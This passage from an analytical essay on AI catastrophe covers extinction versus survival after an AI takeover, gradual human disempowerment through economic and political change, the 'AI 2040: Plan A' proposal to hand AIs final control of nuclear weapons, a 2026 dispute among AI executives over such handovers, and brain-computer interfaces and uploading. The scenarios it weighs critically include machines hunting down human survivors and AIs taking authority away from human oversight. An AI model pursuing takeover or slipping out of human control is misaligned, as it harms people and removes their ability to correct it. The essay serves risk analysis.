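where Q is the chance of avoiding E once the catastrophe has happened. The last term covers permanent losses that arrive without any such catastrophe. When E is extinction, Q is the chance that somebody survives. Evidence that AI could crash power grids or start wars raises P(C). It tells us almost nothing about Q, which depends on who is left afterwards, how they live, and whether anything is still trying to kill them.

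That last condition limits the argument from scattered populations. The argument works well for disasters that end, such as a war or a famine, because the people they miss can start again. Machines that remained in control could keep looking for survivors. In the race ending, they find and kill them, including people in bunkers and sailors in submarines. The *Truthdig* article on the survival of the species likewise describes a predicted death toll that includes people in the Amazon rainforest, northern Siberia and Antarctica.

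The machines would need a reason to search for every last survivor. If they killed people to stop them from building a rival AI, they wouldn't have that reason to kill a few thousand hunters in a rainforest, who can't make computer chips. An AI that planned far ahead might kill them anyway, because their descendants could learn to. If the machines heated the planet, they wouldn't need to search, since a planet too hot for farming in Europe would soon be too hot in Siberia as well. Extinction in the strict sense therefore seems to require machines that either make the Earth uninhabitable or are determined to leave nobody alive. Both are conceivable, but the usual evidence that AI is becoming powerful and hard to control doesn't establish either.

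Some people might survive by leaving the Earth. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a colony on Mars, ships that flee for ever, and planets where conditions happen to suit humans and break machines. But no self-sufficient settlement exists beyond Earth today, and Mars suits robots much better than people. Escape might protect humanity in a few centuries, but it would not help against a takeover in the next few decades.

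Finally, a group may survive the disaster and still die out. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from the loss of a population able to reproduce, because the last members of a doomed group might live for decades, and technology might still save them. A few hundred people in the Arctic might have descendants on every continent after thousands of years if no machines were left in the world, but if machines held all the other land, the group would survive only until the machines had a use for the Arctic.

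## Loss of control without extinction

Humans could also lose control of the world without any AI attacking them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary decisions by companies, consumers and governments could bring this about, even if AI improves slowly and no AI plots against anyone.

Large institutions treat people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible reason matters more, which is that economies, states and cultures have always needed people to function. A factory owner who needs workers has to keep them alive and fairly willing to work. This need has never gone away, so nobody has seen how institutions would treat people without it.

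### When institutions stop needing people

According to Kulveit and colleagues, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and workers received about 60% of national income for over a century. People spend their wages on what they want, so companies make what people want. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to more complex jobs. If AI could do nearly all mental work, there might be no such jobs left. Workers would then have less to spend, and companies would produce for whoever still had money, which could include AI-run firms that buy mostly from each other.

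Companies can bring about this result without wanting it. A firm that waits for a person to approve every decision loses business to one that doesn't. A human expert takes years to train, while copying an AI takes only computing power, and employers face taxes and safety rules for human workers that hardly apply to AI. Students also avoid training for jobs that AI may soon do, and the resulting shortage of workers gives companies another reason to use AI.

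States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues attribute much of the spread of schooling and political rights to this need. They cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and democracy followed two generations later. They contrast such states with "rentier states", which live on oil or similar revenue and can keep the elite and the army loyal without listening much to anyone else. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might do the same. It could also staff its police and army with machines, which would not refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that even democratic countries could become autocratic once they no longer need human labour for their economies or armies.

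The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas used to need human followers, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI that writes, recommends and reads could keep such an idea going. Kulveit and colleagues' early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes manipulative personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour even in another company's model. But it was mostly people who spread Sydney, because they found it fascinating, so the example is weak evidence that machines can sustain a culture without us.

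Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on the state to step in if the economy stopped serving people would only move the problem. Citizens living on government payments funded by AI profits would depend on the state for their income and lose their economic power over it. Companies can also use their profits to influence politics and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. The assumption matters because mass unemployment could cause a revolt or a financial crash that cuts off investment in AI. Slow change gives people time to object, but also time to get used to each step. Kulveit and colleagues' argument works only if habit and competition outpace the objections.

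### A machine at two dollars an hour

Competition from machines could push wages below what people need to live. Suppose a machine does a task for $2 an hour, and a person who does it equally fast needs $5 an hour to live. An employer who pays the person $3 an hour could save $1 an hour by switching to the machine, and one who refuses to switch will lose customers to a cheaper competitor. As long as employers can get more machines at $2 an hour, nobody who works at the machine's speed can go on earning more than that for the task. To earn $5 an hour, a person would have to work two and a half times as fast as the machine.

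The standard economic reply is comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is worse at everything gains by specialising and trading. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write ten reports or cook ten meals, while a person can write one report or cook five meals. The person is a tenth as good at writing but half as good at cooking, and so should cook. If machine time costs $2 an hour, the work in a meal is worth 20 cents, so the person earns $1 an hour by cooking, which is more than the 20 cents from writing a report but still far short of $5. People earn the most by following their comparative advantage, but that may not be enough to live on.

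The reply is stronger if machines are scarce. If other uses were so profitable that machine time cost $12 an hour, a machine would add $1.20 to the cost of each meal, and a human cook could earn up to $6 an hour. So the disagreement is largely about whether companies can keep adding machines cheaply. A shortage of chips would help human workers, but a shortage of land or energy might not, because people need those too and $5 an hour might no longer be enough to live on. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this outcome, in which entertainment costs almost nothing but necessities become unaffordable. If machines instead made food and housing so cheap that a person could live on $1.50 an hour, a wage of $2 would be enough.

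Rising wages would not settle the question either. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise as machines take over more tasks, then collapse before machines can do everything. Cheap machines make human work more valuable while plenty of tasks still need a person, but wages collapse once there are too few such tasks for all the people who want them.

People can live on money other than wages. The worker in the example works 2,000 hours a year and earns $4,000, but needs $10,000. Someone with $120,000 invested at 5% would receive the missing $6,000, but most people in the world have far less than that to invest. A government could pay it instead. If machines work ten hours for every hour that people work, a tax of 30 cents per machine-hour raises $3 for each hour of human work, which is enough to close the gap if the owners don't use fewer machines or move them abroad.

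Some customers will also pay extra for a human nurse, priest or musician. The $2 machine doesn't limit these wages, because such customers don't accept it as a substitute. But the customers need an income too, so these jobs can support many people only if some money from the machine economy reaches their customers.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path from lost jobs to people who cannot afford basic needs, and concludes that much of the protection would have to come late in that path, by making sure those needs are met. That would be cheap in a rich machine economy but politically difficult, because people with nothing to sell would have to rely on others to keep paying.

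### Shares, votes, laws and AI delegates

The most obvious protection is for people to own the machines. Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership could keep people prosperous but doubt that it would keep them in charge. They cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats did not go hungry, and some of their descendants are still rich. The example therefore supports what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people remain well off while their share of influence shrinks, but it is poor evidence for absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. Owners would reach that point only if they also lost their property, which could happen if they depended on machines or governments to protect it and had nothing to offer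 in return.

People could also use their votes, but Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue while deciding less and less. Politicians might ask AI which laws to pass, how to draft them and what the existing law is. Protest would lose its force if AI surveillance let the state stop it before it began. This part of the argument relies heavily on the comparison with oil states, and Norway is a counterexample. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall. But Norway still needs its people to work and defend the country, so it cannot show what would happen to a democracy that didn't need them.

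Laws could require human approval for important decisions or forbid AI to own property. Kulveit and colleagues support such rules, along with taxes on AI revenue, but expect both to be mostly stopgaps. The more profit a rule prevents, the more companies gain by getting around it, and a country that enforces it may fall behind one that does not. If AI also came to write and interpret the law, people might need its help to exercise their rights.

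Giving everyone an AI adviser that understands this problem and is loyal to them might help, and Kulveit and colleagues include such "delegates" among their proposals. But they argue that making each AI loyal is not enough, because every system can do what its user asks while the total effect is one nobody wanted. For example, each company's loyal AI would advise it to replace workers before its competitors do. Delegates could help people negotiate a way out of this, but only while those people still had labour, votes or property to bargain with.

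### The handover in "AI 2040: Plan A"

Nobody decides that humans should lose power in the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but people who plan a handover can at least attach conditions to it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that "handoverism" is now a Silicon Valley word for the view that humanity will or should hand power to AI. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI company who does not prefer this outcome but sees no other once superintelligence exists, and who fears extinction more. She also describes an essay by Scott Alexander, the blogger who argued with Pinker, that sets out several versions of a handover. As she reads him, he favours the boldest, in which people first satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is aligned and then tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

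Teslo considers "AI 2040: Plan A" the most concrete account of a handover. The AI Futures Project released it in July 2026 as its second scenario, after "AI 2027", and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, AI research becomes public, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without government action, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, according to *AI 2040*, the post announcing the scenario (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026).

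Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the ending in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. In the mid-2030s, the two countries pause at AIs about as capable as the greatest human experts, keep them in guarded data centres and set them to work on alignment. Around 2040, when people are very certain that the AIs are fully aligned, they give the AIs the "sovereignty layer" of government, which includes final control of nuclear weapons. Humans keep the "policy layer" of everyday political decisions. An American president could still govern, but if someone attempted a coup and ordered a nuclear launch, the AI would refuse. Alexander's reason is that the worst remaining dangers would then come from people, who might break the agreement or start a war.

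This handover is more limited than the phrase "ruled by AI" suggests, but it may be hard to keep limited, because whoever has final control over the weapons can also decide whether anyone may take that control back. Humans would keep the policy layer only as long as the AIs respected it, so the arrangement depends on having judged the AIs' alignment correctly. In a comment under *ai 2040 plan a*, the Alignment Forum's copy of the announcement, one of the scenario's writers goes further than the two layers. Discussing the philosophical problems that arise after 2040, the writer says that in practice "we should mostly be handing off to the AIs at this point".

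Consent is another problem. In the scenario, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AIs in 2039 and the handover follows in 2040. Specialists might be convinced by then, but most people would have had about two years to understand a political decision of such importance. Teslo asks what part their consent would play and what democracy would mean afterwards.

The AI Futures Project answers the charge that it is giving power away by arguing that the alternatives are worse. If the race continues, it expects humans to lose control anyway. If a company did manage to align its AI, a handful of people, or even one person, could command the only superintelligences in the world, and almost everyone would be disempowered by other humans. But the group doesn't expect the world to take its preferred path, Plan A. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political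 Feasibility* that individual authors give Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening, and that their own analysis gives the international agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously weakened within ten years.

### The argument between AI companies in November 2026

Handing authority to AI became a public dispute on 25 November 2026, when Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She cited people familiar with internal discussions, an old company slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei had said that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but that in many cases they should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. The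 argument for handing over authority resembles the one for self-driving cars, which is that once the machine is clearly safer, insisting on a human driver leads to more deaths.

Rival executives had already objected to the idea, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have "the agency over the future". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

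Amodei replied the same day that he did not believe people should surrender their free will to AI and that it was "absurd" to suggest he did. He wrote that AI should remain subject to democratic processes and that society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He accused Axios of confusing letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, adds that Amodei accused competitors of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Anthropic said it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight, and Axios stood by its report.

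The report is evidence of what some employees think, but an old slide and some interview remarks don't establish that it is company policy. None of the three executives publicly defended a handover of government. Amodei's distinction is also valid, since a hospital that lets AI read scans still governs itself. But it gives little protection against the gradual process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because governing consists largely of tasks. AI could take over drafting bills, assessing tax returns and deciding whom the police should watch, one task at a time, while an elected minister remained nominally responsible for all of them. Amodei does accept limits on some tasks, including AI building the next generation of AI without adequate supervision. But his complaint about slogans applies to his own company too, unless it can say which other tasks people should keep and why.

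On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In a statement from his office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Taken literally, permanent human control would rule out the last step of Plan A. It would do less to prevent gradual loss of control unless the agreement also defined control, because an official who approves whatever the AI recommends is still formally in charge.

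### When the loss becomes permanent

Disempowerment is permanent once people cannot reverse it even if nearly all of them want to. To reverse it, they would need to understand what had happened, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore". They would also need some means of forcing a change, such as labour to withhold, and the ability to live without the machines they switched off. People might lose these abilities at different times, so there may be no single day on which they lose control.

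Kulveit and colleagues treat the location of such tipping points as an open research question. They propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation, which is a rough sign of whether people can still understand it. These measures would show whether human influence was shrinking. A better way to test whether people could recover that influence might be to have them try, for instance by running a government department without AI for a month.

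The case for a permanent loss of control is weaker than the case for a long one. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the cruellest regimes depended on people, and that systems which failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. Machines would remove that dependence, but AI-run states could still fight each other, break down or change their policies. By the same reasoning as for Bostrom's recurrent collapse, people would probably regain power eventually if they had even a small chance of doing so each century, unless that chance kept shrinking. It might shrink if the machines kept improving while people forgot how to do without them.

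### A comfortable population without power

Machines could take control and still treat everyone well. In Plan A, a "citizen's dividend" rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. If people with such incomes had no lasting influence, machines would have replaced them at work and in power, but people would still be alive and have descendants. Mills reports that Elon Musk expects people to become "like pet Labradors". Kulveit and colleagues consider even this outcome an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct the world's resources towards goals it chose.

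A fully disempowered humanity could not change its rulers even if everyone agreed. Most people today have almost no individual influence on the world and still live good lives, but voters acting together can remove a government. Some people would give up that collective power for good health and great wealth, if they valued it only as a way of getting such things. Others think that running their own affairs is part of a good life, and no amount of wealth would compensate them for losing it.

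Even people who care only about comfort have a reason to keep some power, because without it they could not correct a mistake about the machines' intentions. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz thinks humans are unlikely to survive disempowerment for long, and he knows of no good solution. As with the reserve of five hundred people, the outcome depends largely on whether the machines have a lasting reason to look after them.

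## Merging with machines: implants, gradual replacement and uploading

Elon Musk expects people to end up like pet Labradors to AI, but he hopes brain implants from his company Neuralink will let people keep up with it.

Cyborgisation comes in three degrees. In the mildest, a device restores or adds a function. More than a million people have received cochlear implants, which turn sound into electrical signals for the auditory nerve. Anyone who switches one off stops hearing but goes on thinking as before. In the second, the brain depends on machine parts to think, so switching them off would take away memories or the ability to reason. No implant in use today creates this dependence. The third is uploading, which leaves no biological brain.

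### A word coined for space travel

In *Cyborgs and Space*, Clynes and Kline (1960) coined the word "cyborg" for a human altered to live away from Earth. They compared an astronaut in a bubble of air to a fish that takes a little water along to live on land. A fish with enough engineering skill and a good laboratory, they suggested, would instead build a device for breathing air. Their proposals for humans included a fuel cell to replace the lungs, and small pumps under the skin that would inject drugs when radiation rose or blood pressure drifted. Simple pumps of this kind already worked in rats.

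The machine parts were supposed to work without the astronaut's attention, leaving the astronaut free to explore and think. Someone who had to keep adjusting equipment to stay alive would be "a slave to the machine". This cyborg doesn't threaten to replace anyone, because the machine handles routine regulation of the body and leaves the thinking to the human. The alterations also aren't hereditary, so a cyborg's children would be ordinary humans.

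An astronaut in a psychotic episode might refuse medicine, so Clynes and Kline proposed letting a crewmate or someone on Earth trigger the injection. That may be sensible on a spaceship, but it is uncomfortable because it lets someone else control a device inside a person's body.

### Musk's argument

Musk would divide the work the other way round, with the machine doing most of the thinking and the human supplying the wants. His argument has four premises:

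1. AI will far outpace people at thinking.
2. People fall behind mainly because information passes too slowly between brain and computer.
3. Implants can widen that link enough.
4. A human joined to AI would still pursue human aims.

The first premise is plausible, given how quickly AI has improved, so the argument depends on the other three.

Musk explained the problem with the link in a 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. He said a person communicates at an average of less than one bit per second over a day, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Computers can communicate at trillions of bits per second, so he said even a friendly AI would find a conversation with a human "like talking to a tree". He repeated the comparison in September 2026, according to 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026). He put the human peak at about 100 bits per second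 and added that faster communication would improve the alignment between people and machines.

Musk thinks human aims would survive because he pictures the brain in layers. In his account, the limbic system, an older group of structures, produces appetites and emotions. The cortex plans and reasons, and although it is much more intelligent, most of its work goes to satisfying those appetites and emotions. Phones and laptops already form a third layer that serves the other two, which is why Musk says people are cyborgs now. A superintelligent third layer might continue to serve the limbic system, with humans as its "source of will".

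### What implants could do by late 2026

In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first person with a Neuralink implant. A robot sewed electrode threads into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, and software turns the signals they record into cursor movements. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports 21 participants by January 2026, who control computers, phones and in some cases a robotic arm. BASENOR's *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials* (2026), which relies on a post on X, reports 26 by June.

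Neuralink measures cursor control in bits per second by having people click on targets in a grid. The usual formula for such tasks is

B = log₂(N − 1) × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) / time in seconds

where N is the number of possible targets. On a grid of 900 squares, a correct click is worth about 9.8 bits. Łysoń (2026), in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki*, reports a record of 11.32 bits per second by one participant in the autumn of 2026, which on such a grid would take about 69 correct clicks a minute without a mistake. The company's previous record was 10.39. Antipov (2026), in *Рекорд мозга*, warns against comparing such figures too closely, because laboratories use different tasks and count differently.

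This is well above the 1.4 to 3.7 bits per second that three patients reached in a 2017 Stanford study, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. It is also slightly above the 8 to 10 bits per second that Tesla North gives for able-bodied people using a mouse.

Other implants decode speech from the brain signals of people who try to talk but cannot. In October 2026 Neuralink announced that a patient with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, had produced 75 words a minute in the first week, with 5.8% of the words wrong. 江流川 (2026) points out in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* that nobody outside the company knows whether 75 was the average speed or the peak. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, had reached 78 words a minute in 2023.

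A patient at UC Davis provides better evidence that people can live with such a device. He used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours in 19 months and communicated over 180,000 sentences. He also works full time with it, according to Constantin (2026) in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*.

Reliability is improving too. Neuralink's participants used to spend about 55 minutes a week recalibrating their implants because the signals drift. Łysoń reports that software trained on 50,000 hours of recordings has cut this to about ten minutes for some of them. Combining recordings from several people has not yet improved live performance, so a new user cannot simply start with a ready-made model of the brain. An older type of implant can also last for years. *Performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in people with implanted brain–computer interfaces*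 (Hahn, 2026) reports that most of the arrays in 14 people kept detecting intended movements, in some cases for up to 7.3 years. That is impressive for a medical device, but a healthy 20-year-old who wanted an implant to keep up with AI would need it to last much longer.

All these devices belong to the mildest degree of cyborgisation. They detect what a person is trying to do with a hand or mouth, and don't help anyone reason. Arbaugh's implant gives him roughly what a mouse gives other people, which is a great deal for someone who cannot move their hands. Vance overstates this in *The Merge* by writing that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain".

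### Ten bits per second

Musk forecast in 2024 that implants would reach 100 and then 1,000 bits per second, and perhaps a megabit (a million bits) per second within five years. According to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, Neuralink's best figure that summer was 9.51 bits per second. The record has risen by about a fifth since then, in a little over two years. To reach a megabit by 2029, it would have to rise another 88,000-fold.

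The obstacle may be the brain itself. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people perceive, think and act at about 10 bits per second. A skilled typist, for example, types two words a second. A word has about five characters, and each carries only about one bit because English is so predictable, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

Slow fingers don't explain this low rate, as blindfolded speedcubing shows. In this event, a player studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. One record holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second with hardly any movement, and then took only slightly longer to solve the cube. If hands were the bottleneck, solving the cube would take far longer than memorising it.

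Zheng and Meister call the feeling of a much faster inner life "the Musk illusion". A person could have any of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, so all of them seem to be present at once, but only one will occur. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through an implant at about 10 bits per second, a rate that a telephone could already handle.

The table puts ordinary activities and implants on the same scale. The implant figures for typing and speech are converted from words or characters, using the same assumptions as the typist's figure. The implant typing figure comes from Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, which describes a participant who typed 22 words a minute by trying to move paralysed fingers.

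| Activity | Implant? | Bits per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | No | 5 | Zheng and Meister |
| Using a mouse | No | 8–10 | Tesla North |
| Typing English | No | 10 | Zheng and Meister |
| Listening to English | No | 13 | Zheng and Meister |
| Reading English | No | 28–45 | Zheng and Meister |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | No | 39 | Zheng and Meister |
| Typing by attempted finger movements | Yes | About 2 | Scientific American |
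| Speaking by attempted speech | Yes | About 6 | 江流川 |
| Moving a cursor | Yes | 11.3 | Łysoń |

The figure of 10 bits per second is rough. The estimates here for listening and speaking differ by a factor of three, even though a listener has to take in the same words a speaker says, so much of that gap must come from how researchers count the information in a word. Matt Angle, who runs Neuralink's rival Paradromics, concludes from the same evidence that the limit is below 50 bits per second (Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*). Musk's argument would be hardly any stronger with a limit of 50 than with a limit of 10.

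A more serious objection is that these measurements all come from people using their natural senses and muscles. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, also doubts Musk's forecast but accepts that a faster inner stream of plans or meanings might exist, and that only experiments can settle the question. Better implants could test this. Paradromics has measured more than 200 bits per second through its device in sheep, which shows how much the hardware can carry but not how much a person can express. Zheng and Meister are probably right if people with such hardware still end up near 10 bits per second, and wrong if someone reaches 100 in a task that requires real choices. The results so far favour them slightly, since Arbaugh reached 9.51 bits per second with only about 15% of his electrodes working, and adding electrodes has increased speed far less than proportionally.

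Even complete success would not solve the problem as Musk describes it. A person who communicated at a megabit per second would still be a million times slower than an AI that communicates at a trillion bits per second.

People may not need to be that fast. A prime minister directs a country by talking and reading, at a few dozen bits per second at most. The hard part is understanding what is going on and getting officials to do what one meant, and it is also the hard part of directing an AI. A faster link would help if people had more to tell the AI than they can say, but it would not make the AI do what they asked, so it cannot replace alignment work.

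### Speed or control

A faster implant could also make it harder to tell whether a message comes from the person or the software. Jiang distinguishes what an implant records, what software can decode from the recording, and what the person means to express. With more electrodes, software could pick up words the person considered but dropped, or an emotion they would rather keep private. If the person has to confirm each message, the link is only as fast as the person. Sending the software's best guess without waiting is faster, but the message is then partly the software's.

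Neuralink's newest cursor can already jump straight to the object the software predicts the user wants. This is harmless because the user sees at once when the prediction is wrong. But nobody could check thousands of predictions a second about what to buy, sign or say. Musk's last two premises therefore conflict, because the easiest way to make the combined being faster is to let its human part decide less.

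### What became of the chess centaurs

Chess has the longest record of humans and machines playing as a team. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A year later Kasparov played a match in which both sides could consult a computer, and people began to call such teams centaurs. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines. They finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a weak human with a machine and a good method could beat a strong computer playing alone.

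That advantage shrank as chess programs improved. A player who overrules a top program today usually picks a worse move. Correspondence players are allowed to use programs and can take days over a move. Nearly all of their games at the highest level now end in draws, so whatever the humans add seldom decides the result.

The same pattern has appeared outside chess, though people might contribute for longer in fields like law or medicine, which lack chess's fixed rules and clear goal. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help where the human was better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. An implant might let a person work with AI more smoothly than a keyboard does, but the person would still need to have something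 to contribute.

### Whether competition would remove the human part

Suppose an AI takes one second for each step of a task, and a human brain takes ten seconds to approve a step. A task of a thousand steps takes the AI about 17 minutes alone and about three hours with approval. If the brain approves only every hundredth step, the task takes about 18 minutes, but the brain has checked only 1% of the work. Merged people who competed with AI would be under pressure to approve fewer steps, just as companies are under pressure to stop asking employees for approval.

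Musk could reply that the human part supplies the aim and doesn't need to improve performance, just as an owner can benefit from a business without being useful in it. This is a good reply, but it puts merged people in the position of the owners in the previous section, who stay rich only while something protects their property. An AI that served no human limbic system could spend everything it earned on growth, which would give it an advantage over one that did.

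Another problem is that an AI connected to the brain might make the limbic system happy by stimulating it directly. In experiments in the 1950s, rats with electrodes in certain brain areas pressed a lever thousands of times to stimulate themselves, and some neglected food to do so. A machine layer that could stimulate the brain might find it easier to change what a person wants than to provide it. The person would then be content and still, in a sense, the source of will, but the machine would be choosing what the person wants.

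### Replacing the brain piece by piece

If the speed limit lies in the brain, people could escape it only by replacing the brain. Moravec describes a way to do this in *Mind Children*. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient, scans a thin layer of brain tissue and writes a program that behaves the same way. The patient has a button that switches between the tissue and the program. Once the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. When the skull is empty, the program moves into a new body. In another version, doctors replace neurons one at a time with tiny chips.

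Gradually replacing a brain with chips raises the questions of whether the result would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. The philosopher David Chalmers answered the first in 1995 with a thought experiment. Suppose a patient's neurons are replaced one by one with chips that do exactly what the neurons did. The patient behaves as before and reports that nothing has changed. If experience disappeared during the process, it could vanish suddenly or fade. If it vanished suddenly, one neuron out of billions would make the difference between a conscious mind and none. If it faded, the patient halfway through would see only a faint pink but sincerely report a bright red, and would be wrong about every experience while reasoning perfectly well. Chalmers thinks both are very unlikely and concludes that the experience would stay the same.

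The patient's reports are not evidence either way, because the chips guarantee them. Critics can also accept that the patient's experience would fade. People with Anton syndrome are blind but insist that they can see, so people can be badly mistaken about their own experience. Chalmers answers that these patients have other mental impairments, while the patient with the chips has none. That difference makes fading seem strange but doesn't rule it out, and the strangeness alone is no reason for someone to give up the view that consciousness depends on the chemistry of living cells.

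On the second question, Chalmers imagined in 2010 that doctors replace 1% of a patient's brain each month for a hundred months. Replacing 1% doesn't seem to kill the patient, so the patient seems to survive each month and therefore the whole process. Arguments of this form can fail because small changes add up. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined surgeons who replace a man's cells a few at a time with copies of Greta Garbo's. No single operation turns him into someone else, but by the end he no longer exists and there is a woman with Garbo's body and memories.

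Survival is more plausible for Chalmers's patient than for Parfit's, because Chalmers's patient keeps the same memories and character throughout. But a fast copy would preserve the mind just as well, so survival is plausible because the mind is continuous, not because the operation is slow.

Parfit tested that idea with another case. A machine records all the cells of a traveller on Earth, destroys his body and builds an exact replica on Mars, who remembers stepping into the machine. Many people would accept this as a way to travel. Then an improved machine leaves the traveller on Earth alive. He talks to his replica over a video link and learns that the scan has damaged his heart, so he will die within days. Few people in his position would feel that they were going to survive on Mars, even though the replica has the same memories and character as in the first case.

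The two men can't both be the original traveller, because they are two people. Parfit concluded that what matters is that someone in the future has the right psychological connections to us, such as our memories and intentions, whether or not that person is us. By that standard, dying with a replica on Mars is about as good as ordinary survival. Someone who finds this absurd should probably also refuse to upload by a method that destroys the brain, since it differs from the second case only in that no one is left behind after the copying. Chalmers saw merit in both sides, and wrote that he would be happy to upload if he could do it gradually.

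Uploading everyone would be a dangerous way to settle whether people survive the procedure. If it killed them and left unconscious copies, the copies would still say that it had worked, and the dead people's friends would then upload too.

### How far brain emulation has come

Emulating a brain requires a map of its neurons and connections, knowledge of how they behave, and a computer that can run the simulation. Researchers published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986. A map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons, followed in 2024. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain containing about 200,000 cells and half a billion connections.

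A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a volume of roughly 1.2 million cubic millimetres. When researchers at Harvard and Google mapped about one cubic millimetre of human brain tissue in 2024, the data filled 1,400 terabytes. A whole brain at the same resolution would fill about 1.7 billion terabytes. AI can trace neurons through the images much faster than people can, which may speed up progress, but researchers still have to slice and photograph the tissue.

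Even a perfect map of a brain's wiring may not be enough to simulate it. In 2023 researchers stimulated the neurons of living roundworms one by one and found that signals often travelled in ways they could not predict from the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance. Philip Shiu and colleagues had more success with the fruit fly in 2024. They turned a map of its wiring into a simulation, treating the neurons as simple and nearly identical units, and correctly predicted many of the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts when it tastes sugar. Wiring can therefore explain a reflex, but a person's memories probably also depend on the strength of each connection and on chemistry that the images used for mapping show only in part.

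As of late 2026, nobody has emulated a mouse's brain, let alone a human's. At the current pace, superintelligence is likely to arrive long before uploading. AI might then invent the missing technology, but people could trust it to copy them faithfully only if they had already solved alignment.

### Who would be left

A person with a medical implant remains as human as a person with glasses, so this form of merging does not replace its user. But it does not protect anyone against AI. A paralysed office worker who regains the use of a mouse through an implant faces the same competition from AI as other office workers.

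Implants that let people work more closely with AI could slow the replacement of humans at work and in power, but only while human judgement still improves the result. In chess, human help kept improving computers' play for roughly ten to twenty years after Deep Blue's victory, and AI now improves faster. The advantage would also go first to the few people with implants. Torres fears they might use it against everybody else, in which case merging would keep some humans in power by disempowering the rest.

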